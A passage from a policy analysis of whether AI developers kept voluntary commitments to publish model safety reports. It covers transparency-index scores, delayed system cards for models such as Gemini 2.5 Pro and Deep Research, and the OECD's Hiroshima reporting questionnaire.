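Inflection's score alone can't show that early signing has no effect and Forum membership a large one, because the company may have scored poorly for reasons of its own. No September signatory had joined the Forum by the end of 2024, so there is no second comparison. The Forum members also include some of the richest companies in the world, which can afford more testers, lawyers and technical writers than a company like Stability AI. Early signing, Forum membership and wealth go together here, so this study can't separate their effects.

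Some of the Forum members' lead comes from the scoring. Every member met two of the 30 indicators just by belonging, because the researchers treated the Forum as a way of sharing information about risks. Without those two indicators, the gap between members and other companies shrinks from about 34 percentage points to about 30.

The Forum's lead is also hard to explain if each company decides for itself, because we would not then expect its six members to take the top six places. The difference between members and non-members accounts for about three-quarters of the variance in the overall scores.

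Forum members and non-members are much less divided on the seven reporting indicators, where membership accounts for only about a third of the variance. IBM and Nvidia, which were outside the Forum, scored as well as Google and Amazon, and Cohere scored as well as OpenAI. So individual choice seems to explain model reports better than it explains conduct under the pledge as a whole.

More importantly, the study has no baseline from before July 2023 and includes no companies that never signed. A company that had always reported its safety tests earned the same point as one that started because of the pledge. The scores therefore can't show whether the pledge worked, since even companies with low scores might have done less without it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a progress report after six months, partly to show what they changed because they signed.

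### A wider measure of openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* partly fills both gaps, because it includes companies that never signed the White House commitments and allows comparisons with earlier years. But it covers far more than model reports. Of its 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use it afterwards.

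The researchers scored 13 companies, which averaged 40.7, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, and xAI each scored 14. The researchers scored nine of the companies in both years, and these are the eight for which they give both totals:

| Company | Signed at the White House | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
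| IBM | Yes | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | No | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | Yes | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | Yes | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Yes | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | Yes | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | No | 55 | 18 | −37 |

The most useful comparison is between IBM and Meta. Both signed the White House and Seoul commitments, but the gap between their scores grew from four points in 2024 to 64 a year later. By then IBM had signed the EU's code of practice and Meta had not, but the researchers believe the code had not yet affected how much companies disclosed. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, and AI21 Labs placed second and third without signing either the White House or the Seoul commitments. Writer scored 72, and AI21 Labs scored 66, up from 25 in 2023.

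The fall in the overall average is much weaker evidence, because the researchers changed so much of the index. They kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, reworked 36 and wrote 55 new ones. They also made the index harder on purpose. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

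The set of companies also changed. The researchers added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored below the average. Among the eight companies in the table, the average fell six points, from 53 to 47, compared with seventeen points in the headline figure. Even the six-point drop may be due to the harder indicators.

A third change is that fewer companies wrote the reports behind their scores. All 14 did in 2024, but only seven did in 2025, and the researchers compiled the rest from public documents. The companies that wrote their own averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. The gap exists partly because outsiders can't disclose what a company keeps private, and partly because a company unwilling to write a report is probably unwilling to disclose much anyway. Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 coincided with this change. Meta wrote its own report in both years, so its fall is harder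 to dismiss.

A harder test would normally lower everyone's score, so it doesn't explain why IBM rose by 31 points while Meta fell by 29. Some companies also withheld kinds of information they had published a year earlier. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4, and it stopped saying how many chips it had used in training. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power.

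Companies can also keep publishing system cards but put less in them. In the system card for GPT-4, OpenAI explained how its reviewers and automated systems detected misuse, and how it warned, suspended or banned the people responsible. The researchers found much less about enforcement in the card for o3, the model they scored in 2025. Counting system cards would not reveal this change, because both models had one.

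### Signatories and other companies in the index

The index also allows a rough comparison that Wang and colleagues could not make. Six of the 13 companies had signed the White House commitments. They averaged 48 and the other seven averaged 35, but without IBM the signatories' average drops to 38. Signing therefore seems to make little difference to general openness.

The gap is larger on the five indicators that deal with risks, which are closer to what the pledge asked for. They cover whether a company sets out the risks it considered, publishes its test results at launch, lets outsiders repeat the tests, and says who else examined the model. Signatories met 50% of them and the other companies met 17%. The 2023 edition also showed signatories ahead, though with different indicators and mostly different non-signatories.

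Signatories are ahead of the seven other companies mainly on the subject the pledge covers, which is a little surprising if company choice explains nearly everything and the pledge had no effect. But the difference could well have existed before anyone signed, since the seven others include two Chinese companies, a French one and a maker of image software.

The signatories also differ widely from one another. IBM met all five risk indicators, Anthropic and OpenAI met three, Amazon met two, and Google and Meta met one each. Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their model's risks before release and published the results when they released it. Amazon, Google and Meta had all promised the White House that they would report safety evaluations, though they had set no deadline.

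### Why the Forum's members sit in the middle

Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest when Wang and colleagues rated companies against the White House commitments. In the 2025 index, the five members it covered were all in the middle, with scores from 31 for Meta to 46 for Anthropic. The eight companies outside the Forum ranged from 14 to 95.

The researchers suggest that these large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low ranking but have little to gain from a very high one. If that is right, the company-choice view includes some peer emulation, because a company can only know what counts as embarrassingly low by looking at what other companies publish. It will disclose more when its rivals do and can safely disclose less when they stop, even if its managers feel they are deciding for themselves.

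Some Forum members have similar results on individual indicators as well as similar totals. OpenAI and Anthropic got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Anthropic met all but two of the indicators that OpenAI met. Amazon and Google got the same result on 82. Meta, the exception, matched each of the other Forum members on fewer than 70 indicators, but matched Alibaba and xAI, which are not members, on 75 each. This suggests that belonging to the Forum does not make a company's disclosures resemble those of the other members. It doesn't show that Meta copied Alibaba or xAI, because companies with low scores tend to match by leaving the same things out. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members publish.

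Companies could also get middle scores without watching the ranking. Forum members scored lower than other companies on how they build their models and slightly higher on what happens after release. Smaller companies are often more willing to describe their data and computing power, while large ones can pay staff to write detailed policies on privacy and acceptable use. A company that discloses little about one subject and a lot about another will end up near the middle. The researchers also point out that several developers are defending copyright lawsuits, which gives them a shared reason to say little about their training data.

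Google's answers to the researchers show how rivalry can discourage disclosure. Google, a founding member of the Forum, endorsed the group's agreed method for measuring the computing power used in training but declined to publish its own figure. It argued that competitors could combine the figure with other details to work out its approach, and that attackers might also learn something useful from it.

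### How free the choice is

Researchers may call whatever remains "choice" once they have ruled out the obvious pressures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* contains evidence that at least one pressure, customer demand, differs between companies. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has good reason to ask about training data and safety tests, which someone planning a holiday with a free chatbot is unlikely to do.

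A company's type of customer does not determine how much it discloses, though. Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses, and it scored 39. Another company refused to take part in the index and told the researchers that this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies that serve businesses. Yet IBM, which also serves businesses, disclosed almost everything. Managers with similar customers reached opposite conclusions, as one would expect if company choice mattered a great deal.

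Some companies also have more to lose from openness than others. IBM estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7 million to $8 million. Neither company is likely to lose much if a rival learns how it built such a model. The developers whose models probably used the most computing power, according to Epoch AI's estimates, disclosed the least about it. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company in its position can disclose nearly everything, but not that OpenAI or Google could do so with as little to lose.

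A high score on the index also doesn't necessarily mean a good system card. IBM satisfied the indicator on risk evaluation with seven scores from a single set of tests, which covered harms such as explicit content, discrimination and leaks of personal information. Wang and colleagues had denied IBM the point for safety evaluations because its report on an earlier Granite model had no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Those tests may matter less for a small model, but a reader who wants to know whether a powerful model could help someone make a weapon would learn more from Anthropic's card, even though Anthropic scored 49 points below IBM on the index.

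European law should soon provide a better test of the company-choice view. The EU's AI Act requires developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training data, whether or not they signed the code of practice, and penalties apply from August 2026. In all three editions of the index, training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The researchers expect the law to improve that disclosure, and they matched their indicators to the official template so that later editions can measure the change. If companies that kept this information private for years publish it once they face fines, then they had withheld it by choice and could do so only because nobody required them to publish it.

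## What happened when companies released models without a report

Before the laws of 2026, a company that released a model without a report risked little more than criticism. Several companies did this in 2025, and their responses give a rough idea of which kinds of pressure work. The best-documented case is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no report for its first 22 days. 60 British lawmakers later protested in a letter.

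### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to August 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and said the model beat its rivals on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published nothing about safety tests. Within days it had opened the model to its hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to get it to more people "asap", as TIME later reported.

The first complaint came that same week. Transformer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and pointed out that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". It quoted the promises Google had made to the White House and in Seoul, and compared Google unfavourably with "Anthropic, OpenAI, and even Meta", which had published cards for their models.

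On 2 April, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google released experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback and improve them, and that it would publish a model card at the production launch.

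A week later, on 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) accused Google of apparently breaking all three sets of commitments. Nolan and Kahn had also asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, or its American counterpart had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google did not answer that question.

The first card appeared on 16 April, when Google relabelled the model a "preview". Most of the numbers in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) are capability scores. The safety results are five automated measures, each given only as a change from an older Gemini model. Text violations of the content policy, for example, fell by 3.6 percentage points. Google did not give the starting rate, so a reader can't tell how often either model violated the policy. Google said it had tested for dangerous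 capabilities but left out the results, promising a separate report "coming soon".

Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". He suspected that Google had either not finished its tests or adopted a policy of withholding results until a full release. Google said any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

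Google added the missing results on 28 April, in a much longer version of the card. Google's updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), from 9 May, also includes them. The model had not reached any of the "critical capability levels" in Google's safety framework, at which it could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards, but it had crossed an alert threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks. Google sets alert thresholds well below the critical levels as an early warning, and it responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. This was probably the most important safety finding about the model, and people had been using the model for 34 days before Google disclosed it.

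The April update also mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them. Google published a longer technical report in late June, but PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt development of the most advanced AI, says in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that none of the documents Google had published by then named the testers or said whether any government had taken part. PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June.

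On 29 August, PauseAI released an open letter from 60 lawmakers to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The signatories of PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), who now number 63, include members of both houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" and asked it to do three things:

1. treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
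2. publish a timetable for its future safety reports;
3. state for each model which governments and other outsiders tested it, and when.

Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul. It also gave TIME the information it had withheld in April. The outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model, but Google gave the institute access only after the release on 25 March.

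### Whether Google broke its commitments

The White House commitment requires a report only on models that exceed the industry frontier. Nolan and Kahn thought that Gemini 2.5 Pro "almost certainly" qualified. By Google's figures, it scored 84.0% on a test of advanced science questions, compared with 80.2% for the best rival on a single attempt. But on a test of practical programming it scored 63.8%, below the 70.3% of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Google could have argued that the model was not "overall more powerful", though that would have conflicted with its advertising. Google could not make that argument if the frontier is fixed at the models of July 2023.

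Google instead justified the lack of a report by calling its release "experimental". The White House text covers "public releases" and has no exception for experimental or preview versions. A company may reasonably want to test a model on a few hundred volunteers before it writes a full report, and few people would call that a public release. The same reasoning doesn't apply to offering the model free to hundreds of millions of people.

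A footnote in the May card further weakens Google's explanation. Google had released a newer preview by then, so to avoid confusion it renamed the model described in the April card from "Preview" to "Experimental (03-25)". The April card therefore described the same model that Google had released in March. Google may have wanted feedback before the production launch, but it could have reported on this model without waiting for a better one.

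The White House promise has no deadline, so the delay did not literally break it. The card's contents are easier to criticise under the promise's wording. Reports should include the results of adversarial testing, yet Google specified in both April and May that its table of safety results came from automated tests, not red-teaming. Reports should also discuss fairness and bias, and neither version of the card does, apart from a line in May listing hate speech among prohibited content. Critics wrote much more about the date than about these omissions. Still, the wording is only "should", and a later report could still have supplied the missing items.

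The charge is weaker under the Hiroshima code because the G7 only recommended reports, again without a deadline. Google was therefore at most slow to follow advice that it had supported. Nolan and Kahn wrote that Google committed in October 2023 to comply with the code, while PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) dates Google's signature to 2025.

The lawmakers based their letter on the Seoul commitments. In its briefing, PauseAI accuses Google of violating the spirit of paragraph I and explicitly breaking paragraph VIII.

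In paragraph I, companies promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider the results of outside tests "as appropriate". Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. The UK AI Security Institute received the model only after release, so its findings could not have affected Google's decision to release it. But the paragraph mentions a company's "home government", which for Google is the American one, and the words "as appropriate" leave the choice of testers largely to the company. PauseAI claimed only that Google had breached the spirit of the paragraph, which seems fair.

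The case on paragraph VIII is stronger. A company may answer that no outsiders help to assess its models, but it has to give an answer. Google did not mention outside testers until 28 April, and it did not say whether a government was among them until late August, even though journalists had asked in April.

Google could argue that a general description of how it works with outsiders is enough, because the paragraph refers to companies' "models and systems" in general. The paragraph also sets no deadline and does not require a company to name anyone. I would therefore not call the breach certain, but a promise to explain achieves very little if a company can decline to answer a direct question for almost five months.

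### OpenAI, Meta and xAI

OpenAI had faced a similar complaint several weeks earlier. On 2 February 2025 it launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, for subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reported record scores on two difficult tests but at first included nothing about safety evaluations.

Mowshowitz, in *We're in Deep Research*, called the lack of a system card "strongly against the spirit" of the White House and Seoul commitments. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was also disappointed, but he was concerned about the model's growing capabilities and did not mention a pledge. The day after the launch, OpenAI added a note to its announcement saying that it had tested the underlying model, an early version of o3, and rated its risk as medium. The note said OpenAI would publish a system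 card when it extended access to the cheaper Plus plan.

OpenAI told Mowshowitz it believed that it owed the public information about safety once a model reached Plus users, free users or outside developers, but not when only Pro users had it. This is a better argument than Google's, because far fewer people had access. Still, anyone willing to pay $200 could subscribe, including someone who wanted to misuse the model.

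OpenAI published its *Deep research System Card* (2025) on 25 February, 23 days after it launched deep research for Pro users and the same day Plus users got access. The company wrote in the card that it had done rigorous safety testing before the Pro launch and some further tests before the wider release, so it could presumably have published at least the earlier results at launch. OpenAI had originally expected to reach Plus users in about a month, so the wider release, and the card with it, came slightly early.

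In April, OpenAI announced that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, because the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models beat it on many benchmarks. For example, Google's May card lists GPT-4.1 at 66.3% on a science test on which o3 scored 83.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0%. Under the White House scope clause, OpenAI owed a report only if the frontier is fixed at July 2023 rather than moving as newer models are released.

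Kahn and Nolan raised a safety objection that doesn't depend on the clause. OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks, though below the company's threshold for withholding a model. Without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the newer model had crossed that threshold. That same week, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a safety report, so it was still willing to report promptly on its strongest models.

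Meta, by contrast, did publish a model card for Llama 4. It was out by 9 April 2025, soon after the model, but AI safety researchers criticised it for being short and lacking detail. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, considered it about as limited as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A count of missing cards alone would include Google but not Meta, although for a time both companies gave readers about equally little information.

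There is less evidence on Grok 4. xAI released the model in July 2025, and TIME reported on 29 August that the company had not yet published any safety report. If so, the gap was at least 29 days, but the claim comes from one sentence in an article about Google, and TIME may have missed a recent card. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, so critics could hold it only to the weaker language on reporting in the Seoul text.

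One possible case is from 2026. gentic.news' *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro Released Without Safety Evaluations, Raising Alarm* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March without a system card. The article called such documentation standard for frontier models, but it is an AI-generated summary of a single forum post, so I would not put much weight on it. A missing report in 2026 would also be evidence about compliance with California's new law as much as with the old pledges.

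| Release | First report | Delay | Company's reason | Who complained, and on what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research, 2 February 2025 | System card, 25 February | 23 days | Limited to Pro subscribers | A blogger, citing two pledges; a former employee, citing the model's capabilities |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | Short card, 16 April; dangerous-capability results, 28 April | 22 days; 34 days | Experimental release | Journalists, a think-tank adviser, campaigners and lawmakers, mostly citing pledges; one newsletter also cited rivals |
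| Llama 4, April 2025 | Short card by 9 April | Days at most | None needed | Safety researchers, citing the lack of detail |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | None; OpenAI declined to publish one | No end date | Not a frontier model | Journalists, citing pledges and the model's possible risks |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | None reported by 29 August | At least 29 days, if the press report is right | None reported | A magazine, citing safety commitments |

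TIME gives the delay for Deep Research as 22 days, one fewer than OpenAI's own dates imply.

### The governments that brokered the pledges

Press coverage of these cases does not mention the American, British or South Korean government asking a company for its missing report. The 60 lawmakers signed as individual legislators, not for the British government, and many signed after PauseAI volunteers had emailed their representatives. PauseAI's British director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group was concerned about other apparent violations but had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

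Politics may explain some of the official silence. By the time Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, Donald Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and his vice president, JD Vance, had told the Paris summit that policies for growth should come before safety. The British government had reportedly delayed its own AI legislation to stay closer to the Trump administration. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests.

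British officials had been reluctant to press companies even when the Seoul commitments were new. Four developers had agreed at the previous summit to let the government test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to do so. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* says the publication asked the responsible department whether voluntary promises were enough given this, and the department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

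Most of the people who used the pledges in 2025 had not negotiated them. Journalists and campaigners could quote a company's promise back to it, but they could not offer it anything or credibly threaten it with a new law. The lawmakers came closer to a credible threat, since some of them could vote on such a law.

### What moved the companies

The evidence that government pledges were the main cause of the spread of system cards is mixed. No official seems to have cited the pledges after companies missed reports, but Google and OpenAI did publish late. Google also claimed that it was keeping its promises, which suggests that it cared at least a little about appearing to have broken one.

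Of the models released without a report, Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most likely to fall within the White House scope clause, and both eventually got one. GPT-4.1 probably fell outside the clause and got no report. This is the clearest pattern in favour of the pledges. But the clause covers a company's most powerful models, which are also the ones customers and researchers have the most questions about. OpenAI could have chosen to publish a report for o3 and not for GPT-4.1 even without the pledges.

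If companies published reports because their peers did, rivals as well as researchers should have complained when a model came out without one. Researchers did object, but none of the press coverage includes a complaint from a rival company. This is understandable, since OpenAI could hardly criticise Google seven weeks after launching Deep Research without a card.

There are some signs that companies were becoming laxer together. Within about ten weeks, OpenAI postponed one report, Google postponed another, and OpenAI declined to write a third. Google's argument that an experimental release didn't count also resembled OpenAI's argument about Pro users. This could be imitation, but competition would have pushed both companies to release models quickly anyway. Mowshowitz suspected that OpenAI had rushed out Deep Research in response to the success of DeepSeek's R1, though OpenAI had not confirmed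 this.

The view that each company decides for itself fits these cases best. OpenAI distinguished between subscription plans and Google between experimental and finished models, but neither distinction appears in any of the three texts. Both companies also published their reports on the day of a product milestone, OpenAI when it opened Deep Research to Plus users and Google when it relabelled Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview.

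However, Google published the card earlier than it had planned, unless it regarded the preview as the production launch. Doshi had said on 3 April that the card would come at the production launch, but it came 13 days later, while the model was still a preview. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* also dates its current cards for two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to 10 and 15 April, just after Nolan and Kahn's article. Google may have been catching up on its model cards because of the criticism. When it released its next preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 6 May, it updated the card within three days, though revising a card is much quicker than writing one.

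Even if criticism did lead Google to publish the card sooner, we can't tell which criticism. Transformer had complained about both broken promises and rivals' better behaviour in the same article. Others had compared AI models with cars and planes, or worried about biological weapons. A week before the article that cited all three pledges, Google had also told Fortune that a report was coming. Google never said which complaint, if any, had changed its plans, and a company that denies breaking a promise is unlikely to say that it acted because of that promise.

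An invented example shows how little the card's arrival tells us. Suppose that an observer considers it equally likely that Google responds mainly to its pledges or mainly to comparisons with rivals, and that either kind of pressure would have produced a card within three weeks or so with a probability of 80%. After the card appears, the odds are:

*odds of pledges against rivals = 1 × (0.8 ÷ 0.8) = 1*

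The observer has learned nothing about which of the two matters more. If Google had an 80% chance of publishing by then under outside pressure and a 60% chance without it, the card is only weak evidence for pressure over company choice, by a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.3 to 1. To separate the explanations, we would need a response that one kind of complaint would produce and the others would not.

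Google's disclosure of its outside testers comes closest to showing that the pledge had an effect. The lawmakers' letter appealed to the Seoul commitments, without comparing Google with its rivals, and asked which governments and outsiders had tested the model. Google had left this out of its reports for months, but it gave TIME the names when the magazine covered the letter. The pledge probably helped, because it let the lawmakers ask a precise question that Google had already promised to answer. But the letter also had 60 signatures, and a journalist was on deadline. Google answered in an email to the magazine and did not agree to any of the letter's three demands.

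## What the OECD reporting framework added

While journalists were asking Google who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company was filling in an official questionnaire that included a question about outside testing. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published on 18 April, described outside tests of Gemini 1.5, an older model, and mentioned "a government body" without naming it. The answer did not cover Gemini 2.5 Pro, which people had been using for 24 days.

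The OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima code is a questionnaire. The White House and Seoul commitments had no equivalent, so the framework is the best test of whether regular reporting to an official body changes what companies publish about their models.

### From the Hiroshima code to a questionnaire

In their Trento declaration of 15 March 2024, G7 ministers called for a way to monitor the code and gave the job to the OECD. A task force of 17 organisations advised on the design. Its members included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, so several of the companies that the G7 wanted to monitor helped shape the questions. The OECD tested a draft with 20 organisations from ten countries between 9 July and 6 September 2024 (*Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process*, 2024).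 It launched the framework on 7 February 2025.

The original questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections.

| Section | Questions | Example of what the OECD asks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How the organisation tests whether a system is fit to leave development |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How it protects unreleased model weights |
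| Transparency reporting | 5 | Whether it publishes reports on what its systems can and cannot do |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Whether it trains staff in its risk policies |
| Content authentication | 2 | How it lets users know they are dealing with AI |
| Safety research and investment | 4 | What research it supports on safety, bias and security |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Which digital education schemes it supports |

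An organisation can take part if it is in an OECD country, in a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or in any other country that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. It must answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least once every twelve months. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, officials check only that the organisation is eligible, has answered all the questions and has provided working links. They do not assess whether the answers are true or the practices are good. The OECD also warns that listing an organisation does not endorse its practices or certify that it complies with the code.

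The OECD's only sanction is to remove an organisation from its list, which it can do if the organisation fails to renew its report, gives inaccurate information or behaves in a way that conflicts with its answers. Officials do not check the substance of the reports, so they would presumably rely on a journalist or researcher to find such a conflict.

The OECD now lists organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire, so outsiders can at least see who claims to follow it. This is an improvement on 2023, when there was no official record of who had adopted the code.

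### Reports on organisations and reports on models

An OECD report describes how an organisation manages risk in general, while a system card describes one model as released. A company that releases four significant models in a year should publish four model reports under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) code, but it needs to submit only one report to the OECD, which can be complete without any test results. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls the OECD report a "bird's-eye view" of a whole institution.

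Only one of the 39 questions is directly about model reports. In the first question of the transparency section, the OECD asks whether the organisation publishes clear documents on its systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. It follows up with three more specific questions:

1. how often the organisation updates these documents;
2. how they reflect significant new releases;
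3. which kinds of information they include, from a list that covers the four items in the Hiroshima code and adds other technical documentation.

The G7 had recommended that companies publish model reports, but the OECD asks only whether they do, so a company that publishes none can answer the question by saying so. The other four questions in the same section of the framework cover sharing test results with outside groups, privacy policies, sources of training data and any other forms of openness.

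Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all answered in the same week of April 2025.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 15 April 2025 | 18 April 2025 | 15 April 2025 |
| Length | 10 pages | 28 pages | 30 pages |
| When it publishes model reports | With each model release | "Regularly" | Typically for significant releases that advance the frontier or bring new risks |
| Model reports it cites | System card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Model cards and technical reports, with Gemini 1.5 as the example | Eleven system cards and an addendum |

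All three answered the questionnaire with existing documents. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists links to the company's system cards, beginning with DALL·E 2 from 2022. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) relies even more on existing material. In 36 of its 39 answers, it refers readers to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the website where the company tracks its voluntary commitments. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card it cites came out in February. There is no sign that these companies wrote any of their cards for the questionnaire.

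The companies' answers about when they publish are more informative. The G7 had recommended a report on every significant new release. OpenAI gave the OECD a narrower rule, which excludes new, popular models that neither lead the field nor pose new risks. The company applied much the same rule that month when it declined to publish a report on GPT-4.1. The OECD's framework therefore gave outsiders a written policy to compare with OpenAI's conduct. But OpenAI's rule included the word "typically", which left room for exceptions, and the OECD did not ask why the rule was narrower than the G7's.

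Google's answers to the OECD show the risk of not checking what companies report. Google said readers could find the results of its safety evaluations in its technical reports and model cards. That may have been accurate for earlier models, but at the time the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its newest, still lacked the results of the dangerous-capability tests. An official who opened the card would have noticed the gap within minutes, but officials were not responsible for checking the substance of answers. Asked how its documents reflect new releases, Google pointed to its annual progress reports, which do not help anyone deciding whether to use a model released last month.

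### Who took part in the first round

The first round produced 19 reports. By late November 2025 there were 24, of which nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea one each. Infosys, an Indian technology company, submitted the 25th on 29 December, and the total was still 25 in May 2026.

The first 24 organisations to report included telecommunications companies, consultancies and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, and most had little in common with a frontier developer. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, but three had fewer than ten.

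As with the Seoul commitments, a deadline seems to have prompted companies to report. Thirteen companies promised to take part at the launch, and the OECD set a first deadline of 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Five organisations, including Anthropic and OpenAI, published on the day of the deadline. By 23 April, all of the thirteen except Amazon had reported, according to the OECD's list, and Amazon followed on 31 October. After the April rush, the OECD received only one more report before October.

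This is further evidence that governments can get companies to produce a particular document by a particular date. But the promise was easy to keep, because a company that already had policies and system cards only needed to describe or link to them.

### What researchers found in the reports

Three groups have studied the first round, including the OECD and researchers at the University of Tokyo. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) describes the practices in 20 submissions. The Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the participating organisations, most of them Japanese and four American, and then held a consultation meeting. These two studies looked only at organisations that had chosen to take part, and the OECD was assessing a project it runs itself.

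Bogen and colleagues, most of whom work at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, or the Center for Democracy and Technology, did a broader study. They read all 24 submissions available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework, worked for developers or represented civil society. They deliberately included people who knew little about the framework. But they recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey does not represent the AI industry as a whole. Researchers were the largest group of respondents. About half of all respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail, which is low awareness for people who probably follow AI policy more closely than most.

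The submissions differ so much that it is hard to compare them:

| Feature | Number of the 24 submissions |
|---|---|
| Covered practices across the whole organisation | 13 |
| Combined company-wide policies with material on specific models | 10 |
| Concentrated on specific models | 1 |
| Wrote mainly as a developer | 8 |
| Wrote mainly as a deployer, meaning a user of AI in its own products or services | 6 |
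| Took a mixed or other perspective | 10 |
| Made extensive use of links to outside material | About 8 |

The reports ranged from 9 pages to 60, with Microsoft's the longest, and their length had little to do with how powerful an organisation's models were. Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions lists 22 pages from MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, and less than half as many from Anthropic. However, a short report full of links may lead to far more information than a long one, and Anthropic's system cards are among the most detailed in the industry.

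Bogen and colleagues warn that links make it hard to track an organisation's practices over time, because companies keep changing the linked pages. The OECD has preserved the answers but not the linked material that supplied most of their content. For example, Anthropic referred the OECD to a hub that includes its *Voluntary commitments* page. That page now discusses the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic did not publish until December 2025, so someone who follows the references in the April 2025 report will find a description of later practices.

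The main criticism is that most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify", as Bogen and colleagues found. Organisations described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave results such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. The vagueness was partly due to how the questions were worded. A company asked whether it has a privacy policy can say yes without explaining how it keeps personal details out of a model's outputs.

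Bogen and colleagues found that some companies under intense public scrutiny gave less detail than their resources allowed, and relied on system cards and policies they had written for other purposes. Smaller organisations more often answered in the report itself, but some mixed useful information with advertising, since an OECD listing can make a tiny firm look more established.

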